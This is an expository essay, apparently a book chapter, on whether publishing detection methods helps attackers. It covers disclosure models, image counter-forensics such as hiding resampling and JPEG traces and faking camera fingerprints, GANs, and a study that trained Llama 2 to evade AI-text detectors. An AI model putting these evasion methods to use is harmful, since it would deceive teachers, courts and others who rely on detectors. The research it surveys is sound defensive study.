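Kerckhoffs's rule is about how to design a system. It doesn't address whether to publish an existing system that probably has flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under certain assumptions, publishing such a system helps attackers and defenders equally.

He began with models of software testing, in which testers find the obvious faults first and then increasingly rare ones. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test finds a fault is roughly K/t, where K depends on the program's initial quality. An attack is a hostile test, so the same formula gives the attacker's chance of success.

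Suppose that hiding a program's source code, the version that programmers write and read, makes every fault λ times harder to find. The attacker's chance on each try is then:

- code open to defenders and attackers: K/t
- code open to defenders only: K/(λt)
- code closed to both: (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

In the last case, the defenders' t hours of testing are only as effective as t/λ hours with the code open, so more faults remain. But each fault is also λ times harder for the attacker to find, and the two effects cancel. Anderson cites an estimate of λ between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5 and K is 1, then after 10,000 hours of open testing, an attacker with the code can break the program about once in 10,000 hours of trying. The figure is the same if the code is closed to everybody. It rises to 50,000 hours if the code is closed only to the attacker, which is what a company hopes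 for when it keeps its code to itself. Anderson thought that this advantage would fade once large numbers of outside testers, who also lack the code, did most of the testing.

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later paper by Anderson, sets out the assumptions more fully. Faults must be independent of one another and numerous enough for statistics to apply, and people must find them at random and repair them at once. Anderson described the result as a guide to where open and closed systems really differ, because real systems break these assumptions in important ways.

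Virus scanners violate most of the assumptions behind K/t, if each malicious file that a scanner misses counts as a fault. Cylance's faults were far from independent, because one weakness let hundreds of files through, and the company had not repaired its home edition seven weeks later. Malware authors also don't search at random. They start with a file they want to use and change it until it passes. The more basic problem is that repairing an ordinary program leaves fewer faults to find, whereas people keep writing new malware, so a scanner's supply of faults doesn't run out in the way that K/t requires.

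Two of Anderson's exceptions fit scanners better than his main result does. The first is a program with a million faults, each so rare that finding it would take a billion hours on average. An attacker will come across some fault after about 1,000 hours, but the chance that a defender who has tested for a million hours has already found that particular fault is only about one in a thousand. A malware author is in the attacker's position, because he needs only one disguise that works. The second exception concerns the processors that banks use to protect the PINs of cash machine customers. They had been around for some 20 years and had received little attention outside the payment industry. After the first published attacks in late 2000, researchers soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had protected the banks for two decades, but it had also kept away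 people who might have found the related weaknesses while there was time to redesign the processors.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, wanted to explain why computer security experts distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

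| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

He thought that secrecy works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly. In his 2001 draft, he had also considered whether attackers can learn from each attempt and whether they can share what they learn. All three factors weaken the case for secrecy in a scanner. Attackers can test endlessly and learn something from each verdict, and Scan4You made a business of helping them do so.

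On the Full Disclosure mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's example of the program that freezes under attack, because an attacker needs only one copy of a program and can run it as often as he needs to. Swire answered that an attacker may not have continuous access to software on somebody else's system. Both points can apply to the same modern scanner. Attackers could endlessly test the part of Cylance's product installed on the customer's computer, but not the scoring on the company's servers, which Cylance could also repair without waiting for customers to install an update. An attacker could still submit files to the servers and read the verdicts, but the company had a chance to notice him doing it.

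Swire also distinguished a pit from a hidden camera. An attacker who sets off a pit learns where it is, but a camera can watch him many times without his noticing. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that his model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. A scanner that blocks a file at once works like a pit. VirusTotal works partly like a camera, since a malware author who submits a file sees the verdicts but not which analysts study the file afterwards or what they do with it. Under Swire's model, this seems to be the secrecy defenders should value most, and they can keep it without hiding how any scanner works.

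Facts about virus scanning fall into several categories of Swire's table. That scanners look for known patterns is in the public domain, so repeating it changes nothing. A sample of new malware belongs under information sharing, because it helps antivirus companies a great deal but could also help criminals copy it. VirusTotal handles this by making the file itself available to partners and qualified customers. The text of a new signature is closer to the military case. Swire thought that disclosure helps most when there are many defenders and nobody can reach them privately, but an antivirus company can send a signature to all its customers without announcing it. SpamAssassin's rules seem to belong with the military case too, since a rule posted to a mailing list soon stopped working.

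It is harder to decide how to disclose a weakness in a classifier. Cylance could have repaired its product after a private warning, and its customers would have been safer in the meantime. But other companies that sold learned classifiers could learn from the case only because Skylight published it. Researchers who build deepfake detectors now face a similar choice about what to release.

### Why a software patch is different

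A patch, the correction a software company sends out to close a flaw, also shows where the flaw was. Swire argued that if Microsoft told only authorised technicians how to repair its email program, thousands or even millions of people would need to know, and the secret would soon leak. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need a leak, because software can compare a program before and after a patch and automatically generate an attack on the unpatched version.

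*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets when the finders of a flaw disclosed it in full rather than in a limited way. Full disclosure also raised the risk of a first attack. Anderson observed in the early 2000s that most attacks over networks used flaws for which companies had already issued patches, so many of the victims could have protected themselves. Some economists concluded that researchers should delay disclosure, while others wanted it sooner or wanted software companies to bear more liability. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

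The argument for publishing patches is stronger than the argument for publishing a scanner's cues. A patch can reveal an attack, but that attack no longer works on a computer once the patch is installed. A scanner with the latest signatures recognises malware that the scanner's maker has already seen, but the malware's author can change the file and test it again the same afternoon.

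## Photo forensics and the hiding of editing traces

Spammers and malware authors learn a defender's cues by testing against them, but a photo forger could read about them in academic journals, where researchers published their methods for detecting edits. Their field, image forensics, was well established before deepfakes appeared. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record each pixel's brightness and colour, and both cameras and editing programs leave regularities in those numbers that the eye cannot see.

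In the 2000s some researchers also began to publish ways of hiding these regularities, a practice known as counter-forensics. In their overview *Counter-Forensics* (2012), Böhme and Kirchner, two early contributors, compare it to codebreaking, which shows cryptographers which of their ciphers are weak. They insist that such work does not amount to helping the perpetrators.

### The pattern left by resizing

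Someone who pastes a person into a photograph usually has to resize or rotate the pasted part to make it fit. The editing program then has to calculate pixel values that no camera recorded. Suppose it enlarges the row 10, 14, 20 to five pixels. It keeps the three known values and fills each gap with the average of the values on either side, which gives 10, 12, 14, 17, 20. Every second value is now exactly the mean of its neighbours:

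x₂ = ½x₁ + ½x₃ and x₄ = ½x₃ + ½x₅

In an untouched photograph a pixel may equal the mean of its neighbours by chance, but this won't happen at every second pixel across a whole region. Rounding weakens the pattern a little. Between pixels with values of 10 and 15, the program has to store 12 or 13 instead of 12.5, so an analyst has to accept values close to the mean. Other enlargements and rotations produce more complicated averages, which also repeat at regular intervals.

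Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed how to find the pattern in any part of an image. An analyst does not know which pixels the program calculated or which averages it used, though knowing either would reveal the other. Their method therefore estimates both together, using each estimate to improve the other. It worked on uncompressed and minimally compressed images, but heavier compression changes the pixel values and obscures the relationship between neighbours.

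Cameras also calculate some pixel values. Each cell of a typical sensor records only red, green or blue light, and the camera fills in the other two colours from nearby cells. This too leaves a periodic pattern, but in predictable places, so analysts treat it as a sign that a picture came from a camera.

Kirchner and Böhme (2007) found a way to resize and rotate pictures without leaving the periodic pattern that most detectors relied on, and refined it in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images* (2008). The dependence between any few pixels is faint, so a detector adds it up over many repeats. Their method makes the resampling calculation slightly irregular, so the faint signals no longer add up. It reduces the irregularity near sharp edges, where it would show as jitter, and treats the coarse and fine detail of the picture separately.

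They tested the method on up to 200 images, with the detector set to a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The detector was very good at finding ordinary rotation, enlargement and moderate shrinking. The new method substantially lowered the detection rate, but the detector still caught the processing in 10 to 20 per cent of cases. A forger who needs one particular picture to pass examination might not accept that risk.

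The picture also lost some quality. Engineers measure such losses by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a higher figure means less damage. The ratio is 20 × log₁₀(255/e), where e is the typical difference between corresponding pixels in two pictures, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Kirchner and Böhme's rotated images scored about 40 decibels against ordinarily rotated ones, a typical difference of about 2.6 brightness levels. Their resized images scored between 30 and 40 decibels, a typical difference of up to about 8 levels.

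They suspected that the method might leave traces of its own. One of its steps is a smoothing operation called a median filter, and by 2010 other researchers had shown how to detect median filtering by itself. *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics* (2017) presented a detector trained to recognise both ordinary resizing and resizing whose traces had been hidden.

### What JPEG compression leaves behind

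Most photographs are JPEG files, and the compression leaves a trace that is easy to measure. A JPEG program divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 numbers, called coefficients, which describe how much coarse and fine variation the block contains. It divides each coefficient by a fixed step, q, and rounds the result to a whole number:

stored value = round(coefficient / q), and recovered value = q × stored value

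If the quantization step q is 10, the file stores a coefficient of 23 as 2, which becomes 20 when someone opens the picture. A coefficient of 27 becomes 30. The recovered values are all multiples of 10, so a chart of them has tall peaks at those multiples and gaps between them. Rounding the pixels spreads the peaks slightly but seldom fills the gaps, which remain even if someone saves the opened picture in an uncompressed format.

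Böhme and Kirchner imagine a judge ruling on a traffic accident. The judge might accept compressed photographs that somebody emailed to an insurer. But if one side says that its photographs are the original raw files, traces of JPEG compression are evidence against that claim. Compression is an innocent operation, but its traces matter here because they contradict what that side said about the photographs.

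*Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression* (Stamm and Liu, 2011) describes how to remove such traces by adding noise to the coefficients, which spreads them out from the peaks and fills the gaps. The noise is based on a statistical model of how the coefficients were distributed before compression. Böhme and Kirchner review an early test on 244 images, in which a standard detector recognised the compression in only 4 per cent of treated images saved at high quality, 7 per cent at medium quality and 18 per cent at low quality. The reported results do not include the detection rate for untreated images, which Böhme and Kirchner assume was close to 100 per cent, or the false alarm rate.

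The noise can restore the shape of the chart, but it cannot recover the original values. In the example, it moves the recovered 20 to a random point between 15 and 25, regardless of the original value, 23. If coefficients are spread evenly within each step, this shift doubles the average squared error from compression. The treated picture is noisier than it should be.

Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011), in *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics*, measured how much the noise added to hide JPEG compression damages a picture, and concluded that methods of this kind are "bound to leave characteristic traces". When they adjusted the noise to make it less visible, it no longer hid the compression completely. In *Countering JPEG anti-forensics* (2011), the same researchers used the damage to detect forgeries. They compressed a suspect picture again at several quality settings and measured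 how noisy each result was. If the picture was first compressed with a rounding step of 10, using that step again rounds every value between 15 and 25 back to 20, which removes the added noise. A step of 3 rounds 16 to 15 and leaves most of the noise. The setting at which the noise disappears therefore also reveals the original compression. On a large set of images, they correctly identified forged images 97 per cent of the time.

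*Revealing the trace of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013) describes a detector that does not depend on which table of quantization steps the original compression used. It reports an average accuracy of 93 per cent, or above 99 per cent excluding pictures with almost lossless compression. The exception makes sense because very small steps need very little noise to hide them. Li, Luo and Huang (2012) reached about 99 per cent by using the relationships between coefficients in neighbouring parts of a photograph, which exist because those parts resemble each other and which the added noise destroys.

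These are strong results, but each detector came after the hiding method it was designed to catch. In *Countering Counter-Forensics*, Lai and Böhme (2011) built a detector for hidden compression, improved the hiding, and then found a way to detect the improved version. In *Detectability-quality trade-off in JPEG counter-forensics* (2014), Valenzise and his colleagues tested the limits of this type of detector by adding a step that cleans up the noise. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* reports a method that defeated existing detectors of both compression and its concealment, with a reasonable loss of quality. So the claim that hiding is "bound to leave" traces was too strong if it means traces that the detectors of the time could find.

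A forger cannot change how he hid his edits once he has released a picture, but analysts can examine the same file again when they have better tests. The Bakelite that helped Van Meegeren's forged paintings pass examination in his day now identifies them as fakes. Later testing helps a historian or a court of appeal more than an editor who has to decide within an hour whether to publish.

### Copying a camera's fingerprint

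Image forensics can also link a photograph to one particular camera. Small variations in manufacturing make some cells of a sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others, and the same cells do so in every picture. The effect is very weak. According to Fridrich, one of the researchers who developed the technique, it typically changed brightness by about 0.7 of a level on the scale from 0 to 255 (an average squared deviation of 0.5) in an evenly lit grey picture from one four-megapixel camera.

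An analyst recovers this "fingerprint" by taking many photographs from the camera, filtering out their visible content and averaging the remaining noise. Averaging tends to cancel out the random noise and leave the fixed pattern. The analyst then measures how strongly the noise in a questioned photograph correlates with the pattern. A clearly positive correlation is evidence that the camera took the photograph.

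Anyone with enough photographs from a camera can do the same averaging and then add the result to a picture from a different camera. Böhme and Kirchner describe an experiment on pictures taken with a Canon S70. The experimenters first suppressed the S70's fingerprint, which required access to the camera, and then inserted the fingerprint of a Canon S45. The altered pictures correlated with the S45's fingerprint about as strongly as pictures taken with that camera.

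Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, considered an attempt to frame someone. Eve collects photographs that Alice has posted online, estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera, and adds it to an incriminating picture. The standard test then attributes the picture to Alice's camera. But Eve's estimate is an average, so it still contains some of the random noise from each photograph she used, roughly a twentieth of it if she used 20. The noise in the forged picture therefore resembles the noise in each stolen photograph slightly more than it should for two pictures from the same camera.

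Alice can check for this with what Goljan and colleagues call the triangle test. She first makes a clean estimate of her own fingerprint from new photographs that Eve cannot have used. Then she measures how strongly the noise in the forged picture, J, and in one of her old photographs, I, correlates with that fingerprint, K. From these two correlations she can predict the third side of the triangle, the correlation between J and I:

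predicted corr(I, J) = corr(I, K) × corr(J, K) × μ / q²

Here μ corrects for the content of the two pictures, since the fingerprint is weaker in dark areas, and q, which is at most 1, measures the quality of Eve's estimate. If the measured correlation is well above the predicted value, Eve probably used that photograph.

The researchers forged six pictures taken with a different Canon model, and measured the prediction's usual error on 669 innocent photographs, meaning ones Eve had not used. They gave Eve a good estimation method and adjusted the strength of the fake fingerprint to match genuine pictures. The table shows the share of her source photographs that the test identified, with the range across the six forgeries. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent photographs that the test wrongly identified as ones she used.

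| Photographs Eve used | Identified at a false alarm rate of 0.1% | Identified at a false alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 95–100% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 40–98% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 6–61% |

One of the worst results at the stricter setting came from a picture whose overexposed sky filled more than a quarter of the frame. Pixels already at maximum brightness cannot carry a fingerprint.

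Alice does not have to identify every photograph Eve used, so her position is better than the bottom row suggests. If she still has all 100, a 20 per cent detection rate gives about 20 matches, whereas chance would produce one match in every thousand photographs. Goljan and colleagues also combined the evidence from many photographs into a single test. With 40 photographs drawn at random from a pool in which Eve had used half, this raised the detection rate from 48 to about 99 per cent at a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate. If Alice has none of the source photographs but Eve has forged two pictures with the same fake fingerprint, Alice can compare the two forgeries. At the same false-alarm rate, this caught between 82 and 99 per cent of forgeries when Eve had used 20 photographs, and between 40 and 85 per cent when she had used 100.

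Eve can learn from the published triangle test that she should collect more photographs. The researchers expected that testing photographs one at a time would be quite unreliable if she had more than 200. The test therefore protects someone who has posted a dozen pictures much better than someone who has posted a thousand. In *Attacking the triangle test in sensor-based camera identification*, Marra, Roli and colleagues (2014) then attacked the test itself, as a forger would.

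Eve's picture should also have the compression settings and colour pattern of Alice's camera model. If she tries to remove the fingerprint of the camera that took the picture, the extra processing may show, so Goljan and colleagues thought she would do better to leave that fingerprint in place and destroy the camera. They concluded that planting a fingerprint without leaving a trace is much harder than people had thought.

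Camera makers have since weakened the fingerprint without meaning to help forgers. The method works only if a photograph's pixels line up with the sensor's cells. *Sensor Fingerprints*, a later chapter, explains that smartphones now interfere with identification by correcting lens distortion, steadying the image electronically and combining several exposures into one picture.

### Hiding a message in a picture

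People who hide messages in pictures, a practice called steganography, face almost the same problem as photo forgers. They make small changes to an ordinary image and hope nobody notices that it contains a message. Böhme and Kirchner recall an attempt to hide messages in JPEG pictures and then smooth away the visible boundaries between blocks, which the changes had made more pronounced. The smoothing fooled only the exact measure of blockiness that the designers had used, and analysts who measured blockiness in another way detected the messages easily.

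In 2010 Tomáš Pevný, Tomáš Filler and Patrick Bas published HUGO, a more careful scheme for hiding messages in pictures. It places its changes where they least disturb a very large set of statistics, modelled on those that a leading detector measured. The designers then held a public contest in which entrants knew the algorithm and had to pick out the pictures that contained messages. The entrants did much better than chance, and the winning team, which included Fridrich and Goljan, relied on statistics beyond those that HUGO preserved. Publishing HUGO helped its opponents, just as knowing the old detector had helped HUGO's designers against that detector.

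### Fooling one detector or all of them

Böhme and Kirchner call an attack "targeted" if it exploits the weaknesses of one detector, usually one the forger knows. Every hiding method described above for photographs is of this type. In a "universal" attack, the forger tries to preserve or restore as many properties of a genuine photograph as possible, so that the picture also passes tests the forger doesn't know about. Böhme and Kirchner regarded it as an open question whether any universal attack could withstand several detectors together. Applying every known targeted attack to the same picture generally doesn't work, because the attacks interfere with one another.

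Restoring the signs of a genuine photograph can go too far. One such sign is the colour pattern that cameras leave, which editing destroys. Kirchner and Böhme found a way to put it back with little change to the picture. In a test on 1,000 images, a detector separated originals from manipulated versions perfectly, but every manipulated version passed as genuine once they had restored the pattern. However, the restored pictures tended to score higher than genuine ones, because real cameras keep processing a picture after they fill in the colours, which weakens the pattern. An analyst could therefore be suspicious of a picture whose pattern is unusually strong.

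A perfect universal attack has a mathematical definition. For every possible image I, let P₀(I) be the probability that a genuine process would produce it, and P₁(I) the probability that the forger's process would. The difference between the two is

D = Σ P₀(I) × log [P₀(I) / P₁(I)]

with the sum taken over all possible images. If D is zero, the two processes produce exactly the same images equally often, and no test can ever tell them apart. Nobody can calculate D for real photographs, because nobody knows how probable each possible photograph is. Analysts and forgers both work with simplified models of what photographs are like, and Böhme and Kirchner describe their rivalry as a competition for the best model. A forger can never be sure that his picture will pass a test that somebody invents next year.

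A forger may be able to hide editing traces much more easily by shrinking the picture and compressing it heavily, as people do with photographs they post online. This destroys many subtle traces and looks ordinary. It works less well if somebody can demand the original file, as a court might, because the forger can no longer plausibly claim that the reduced picture came straight from the camera.

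Böhme and Kirchner saw little future in keeping forensic methods secret. The advantage would be temporary and uncertain, and evidence used to convict someone in a public court has to withstand examination by independent experts, who would learn the method. A mail provider, by contrast, does not have to defend its spam filtering in court.

They advised analysts to combine several cues, so that a forger has to fool all of them at once, and to use machine learning when there are too many cues to handle. Popescu and Farid had already conjectured that forgers would find it harder to fool every tool as the number of tools grew. Böhme and Kirchner replied that researchers still had to measure how much harder. They found it somewhat reassuring that, as of 2012, nobody had published an attack on forensic methods based on machine learning.

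## Detectors used to train generators

Two years after Böhme and Kirchner's overview, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) turned attacking a detector into a training method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They taught a generator to produce images by training it to fool a learned detector that improved at the same time.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each is real. A high score therefore means that an image is probably real, whereas for the detectors described so far it means that the image is probably fake. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who each improve in response to the other. The comparison is inexact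 because a GAN's training depends on the discriminator providing something very close to instructions for correcting the generator's images, which police do not normally give counterfeiters.

### What the generator learns from the discriminator

Training alternates between two steps. First, the training program holds the generator fixed and adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise its scores for real images and lower them for generated ones. Then it holds the discriminator fixed, has the generator produce a new batch of images, and calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the discriminator's score. It works backward through the generator to find which parameter changes would shift the pixels in that direction, then makes those changes, so the next round starts with a slightly better generator. The generator's training therefore has full access to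 a detector, the discriminator, which is itself retrained every round.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single quantity, V, which the discriminator's training makes as large as possible and the generator's training makes as small as possible:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

D(x) is the score of image x. The first part is highest when real images score close to 1, and the second is highest when generated images score close to 0.

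For a fixed generator, it is possible to work out the best discriminator exactly. Let p(x) be the probability of an image among real images and q(x) its probability among generated ones. That image contributes p(x) × log D(x) + q(x) × log(1 − D(x)) to V, and the sum is largest when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If portraits with perfectly even lighting make up 20 per cent of the real images and 60 per cent of the generated ones, the best discriminator scores them 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.75 gives the ratio of the real share to the generated share, one third, so the generator is producing these portraits three times too often. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), an introductory text, calls the best discriminator a "local density-ratio object" for this reason. If portraits with a shadow on one side make up 30 per cent of the real images and 10 per cent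 of the generated ones, they score 0.75. The score rises from even lighting to shadow, and training pushes the generator's output along that slope. When the real and generated shares are equal for every image, the score is 0.5 everywhere, so there is no slope and the generator has nothing more to learn.

With the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the distributions of real and generated data and is zero only when they are identical. If they are identical, no test can tell a forgery from a genuine photograph, as in Böhme and Kirchner's perfect universal attack. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point, assuming that the generator can represent any distribution and that the discriminator reaches its best form at every step.

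Real networks do not meet those conditions. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a guide to GANs, points out that the proof depends on updating the distributions directly, whereas engineers can only update a neural network's parameters. The original paper also described practical difficulties. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude images so confidently that the gradient guiding the generator's updates almost vanishes, so the researchers had to change the generator's objective to strengthen it. If the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, it can start producing nearly the same image from many different random inputs.

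GANs produced the best-known synthetic faces of the late 2010s. Most leading image generators since then have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. This makes them slow, so developers still use adversarial training to speed them up. They train a second model to do in a few steps, or even one, what the first does in dozens, and they add a discriminator because pictures made in so few steps otherwise tend to come out blurred. Many fast image and video generators work this way, and their developers need not intend any forgery.

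### One paper that finds a cue, uses it and removes it

A GAN's discriminator can only help correct the faults it detects, and the generator may be unable to correct some of those. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, traced one such fault to the way generators enlarge images. A generator starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it several times, so it has to fill gaps between known values. Some generators fill them with averages, which smooths away fine detail. Others insert zeros, which turns the row 10, 14, 20 into 10, 0, 14, 0, 20, and rely on a learned filter to replace them. Alternating values with zeros creates a very fine pattern, which the usual 3-by-3-pixel filters are too small to remove.

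Any picture can be described as a sum of waves, from broad changes of brightness to variation between neighbouring pixels. Durall and colleagues measured the strength of these waves at each level of fineness, combining all directions to get one curve per picture. The curves of generated pictures differed clearly from those of photographs at the fine end. They gave the curves to a simple standard classifier.

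| Images tested | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Faces-HQ (large faces, from two collections of photographs and two of fakes) | 100% |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs, and fakes from four GANs trained on them) | 100% |
| FaceForensics++ (faces altered in videos), single frames | 85% |
| FaceForensics++, whole videos, by majority vote of the frames | 90% |

Sixteen labelled examples were enough to reach 100 per cent accuracy on Faces-HQ. An earlier neural network needed 100,000 images to reach 99.43 per cent on CelebA, though with different fakes. The Faces-HQ result may overstate the method's accuracy, because the photographs and the fakes came from different places, and the classifier could have picked up differences in how the files in each collection were processed. That is less likely to explain the CelebA result. The lower scores on FaceForensics++ came from small faces, usually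 about 80 pixels across, in which only the inner part was fake.

The same paper then corrected the fault. Durall and colleagues added a term to the generator's training:

total error = usual error + λ × spectral error

The spectral error measures how far the curve of the generated images lies from the average curve of 1,000 real photographs, and λ sets its weight. A generator with a single 3-by-3 filter after the enlargement could not correct its curve even when λ was large, so the researchers also added three layers of 5-by-5 filters at the end.

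After the change, the curves of the CelebA generators lay close to the curve of the real photographs. Durall and colleagues reported 100 per cent detection before the change, but did not report how well their classifier did on the corrected images. A classifier that uses only the curve would presumably have little left to distinguish them from real photographs. Another kind might still succeed, because the curve adds up all directions and so loses differences between, say, horizontal and vertical patterns.

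The correction also made training more reliable. Engineers commonly judge a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical comparison of generated and real images in which lower scores are better. Among the ordinary GANs, those that filled gaps with averages did not improve on this measure and those that used zeros improved unsteadily, while those with the spectral term reached low, stable values. Even a developer who had never thought about detection would therefore have had a reason to adopt the spectral term, and the researchers published their code. Withholding the detector would not have protected anyone, because developers of both detectors and generators needed only the description of the fault.

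A developer can train a generator to correct a cue that gives away fakes whenever a program can calculate how each pixel affects that cue. The inventors of FakeCatcher, a detector that looks for a pulse in filmed faces, mentioned the possibility of a generator that fakes a pulse.

### Rewards in place of slopes

The pixel-by-pixel calculation does not carry over to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers training a language model against a detector therefore use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole passages and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward can be calculated from the detector's score for each passage, so query access to the detector is enough.

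In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (2024), Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues trained Llama 2, a public language model from Meta, to evade detectors. They had the model continue the same opening in two ways, used a detector to pick the more human-looking continuation, and trained the model to prefer it. They likened the procedure to a single round of generator improvement in a GAN. A penalty was needed to keep the model from straying too far from its original state. With a weak penalty, one model fooled its detector very well, but a passage that began as the abstract of a brain-imaging paper changed subject to the British Army at Singapore.

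The researchers measured damage to the model by its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary web text badly. Training took less than a day and raised perplexity from 8.7 to 9.0. It cut the AUC of a detector published by OpenAI from 0.84 to 0.63, and allowing a larger loss of quality lowered the AUC to 0.30. The next table compares training against each detector with training against OpenAI's alone.

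| Detector | AUC before | After training against this detector | After training against OpenAI's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (RoBERTa-large) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Originality.ai | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Winston AI | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPTZero | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Sapling | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The test passages were short, about 120 words or pieces of words, and two of the four commercial detectors were barely better than guessing at the start. Originality.ai was by far the most accurate at first, and most of its decline came against a generator that had never been trained against it. Nicks and colleagues found this unsurprising, because Originality.ai uses a model similar to OpenAI's. GPTZero and Sapling did no worse against that generator than they had before. Training against one detector therefore helped evade some others but not all, and the effect was strongest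 between detectors that worked alike.

The models that fooled their own detectors most completely tended to do poorly against others. Training against Winston AI drove its AUC down to 0.20, but the median across the detectors in that comparison was 0.78, slightly higher than before training. Training against OpenAI's detector brought its AUC down only to 0.63 but lowered the median from 0.75 to 0.63. A plausible reason is that a weak detector has quirks that a model can exploit without writing any more like a person. An AUC of 0.20 is itself suspicious, because it means that Winston AI ranked the machine's text as more human than real human text about four times in five. A defender who knew he was facing that model could reverse the verdicts. A strong detector leaves fewer shortcuts, so the model has to get closer to human writing. Better detectors may therefore be more useful to someone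 training a generator.

Nicks and colleagues advised teachers and policymakers not to rely on the detectors then available. Later work has confirmed that training generators against detectors is effective, but has not shown that it removes every trace of machine authorship. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that detector performance fell by an average of 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the language model and the kind of text. Text from the retrained Gemma, a Google model, was harder for detectors to recognise than text from the retrained Llama, but easier for people. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) tested the approach of Nicks and colleagues against a detector whose features came from learning to tell individual human authors apart, and found that those features held up.

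### Image detectors as a measure of realism

Image developers have since used the method to make pictures more realistic, a purpose with no obvious link to deception. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that image generators are prone to "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens". Training on people's preferences did not fix this, because people often prefer a striking picture to a realistic one. The researchers wanted to measure realism without human judges, and they reasoned that a realistic picture should be hard for a detector to identify as fake.

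Researchers started from FLUX.1-dev, a public image generator, and rewarded it for pictures that two detectors rated as more likely to be real. One detector looks for visible faults such as greasy skin or malformed hands, and the other for faint traces in the noise and fine detail. The researchers also rewarded the generator for matching each picture to its description. To see whether it had learned to make more realistic pictures or only to exploit weaknesses in the two detectors, they tested it with two models not used in training. These were another detector, Effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which rated pictures for realism and also chose the more realistic of a generated picture and a photograph.

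| Training reward | Effort's average score for "real", out of 100 | GPT-5's realism score, out of 100 | Share of contests won against real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 43 | 13% |
| Human preferences (PickScore) | 13 | 45 | 23% |
| Human preferences (HPSv2.1) | 11 | 39 | 19% |
| Detectors | 32 | 93 | 43% |

When the researchers also trained a language model to expand short requests into detailed ones, the generated pictures won 50 per cent of their contests against photographs, which means GPT-5 could no longer tell which picture was the photograph. The improvement clearly carried over to judges outside the training, but two of the three measures came from GPT-5, which may not judge realism as people do. The third came from the detector Effort, whose average score for the pictures doubled but still rated them about twice as likely to be fake as real. Even the second of the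 two detectors used in training gave them an average of only 38 out of 100, up from 21.

Ye and colleagues deliberately trained the generator to "escape" detectors, but they did so because users wanted better-looking photographs. The case is therefore partly deliberate use and partly incidental improvement, though the motive makes no difference to a journalist checking one of the resulting pictures. Keeping the detectors secret would have done little, since members of the team had helped to build both of those used in training. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative for developers without such colleagues, a reward made from a general-purpose model that can read images. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. The wording of the question was refined automatically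 on a small number of labelled examples.

### When the generator is the best detector

A generator can also help to detect its own output. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes news articles from details such as a headline, a date and the name of a news site. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people (average ratings of 2.42 and 2.19 out of 3). The researchers then trained a copy of Grover as a detector on 5,000 of the generator's articles and 5,000 real ones, and it labelled 92 per cent of new articles correctly. The best of the other models reached 73 per cent according to the paper's summary, but about 70 per cent in its detailed results.

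Part of that gap was due to size. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion parameters, about four times as many as its largest competitors. A Grover the same size as those competitors scored 80 per cent, so roughly half of its advantage remained. The table shows how accurately each size of Grover detected text generated by each size of Grover.

| Parameters in the detector | Generator with 1.5 billion | Generator with 355 million | Generator with 124 million |
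|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 355 million | 80% | 91% | 99% |
| 124 million | 71% | 79% | 90% |

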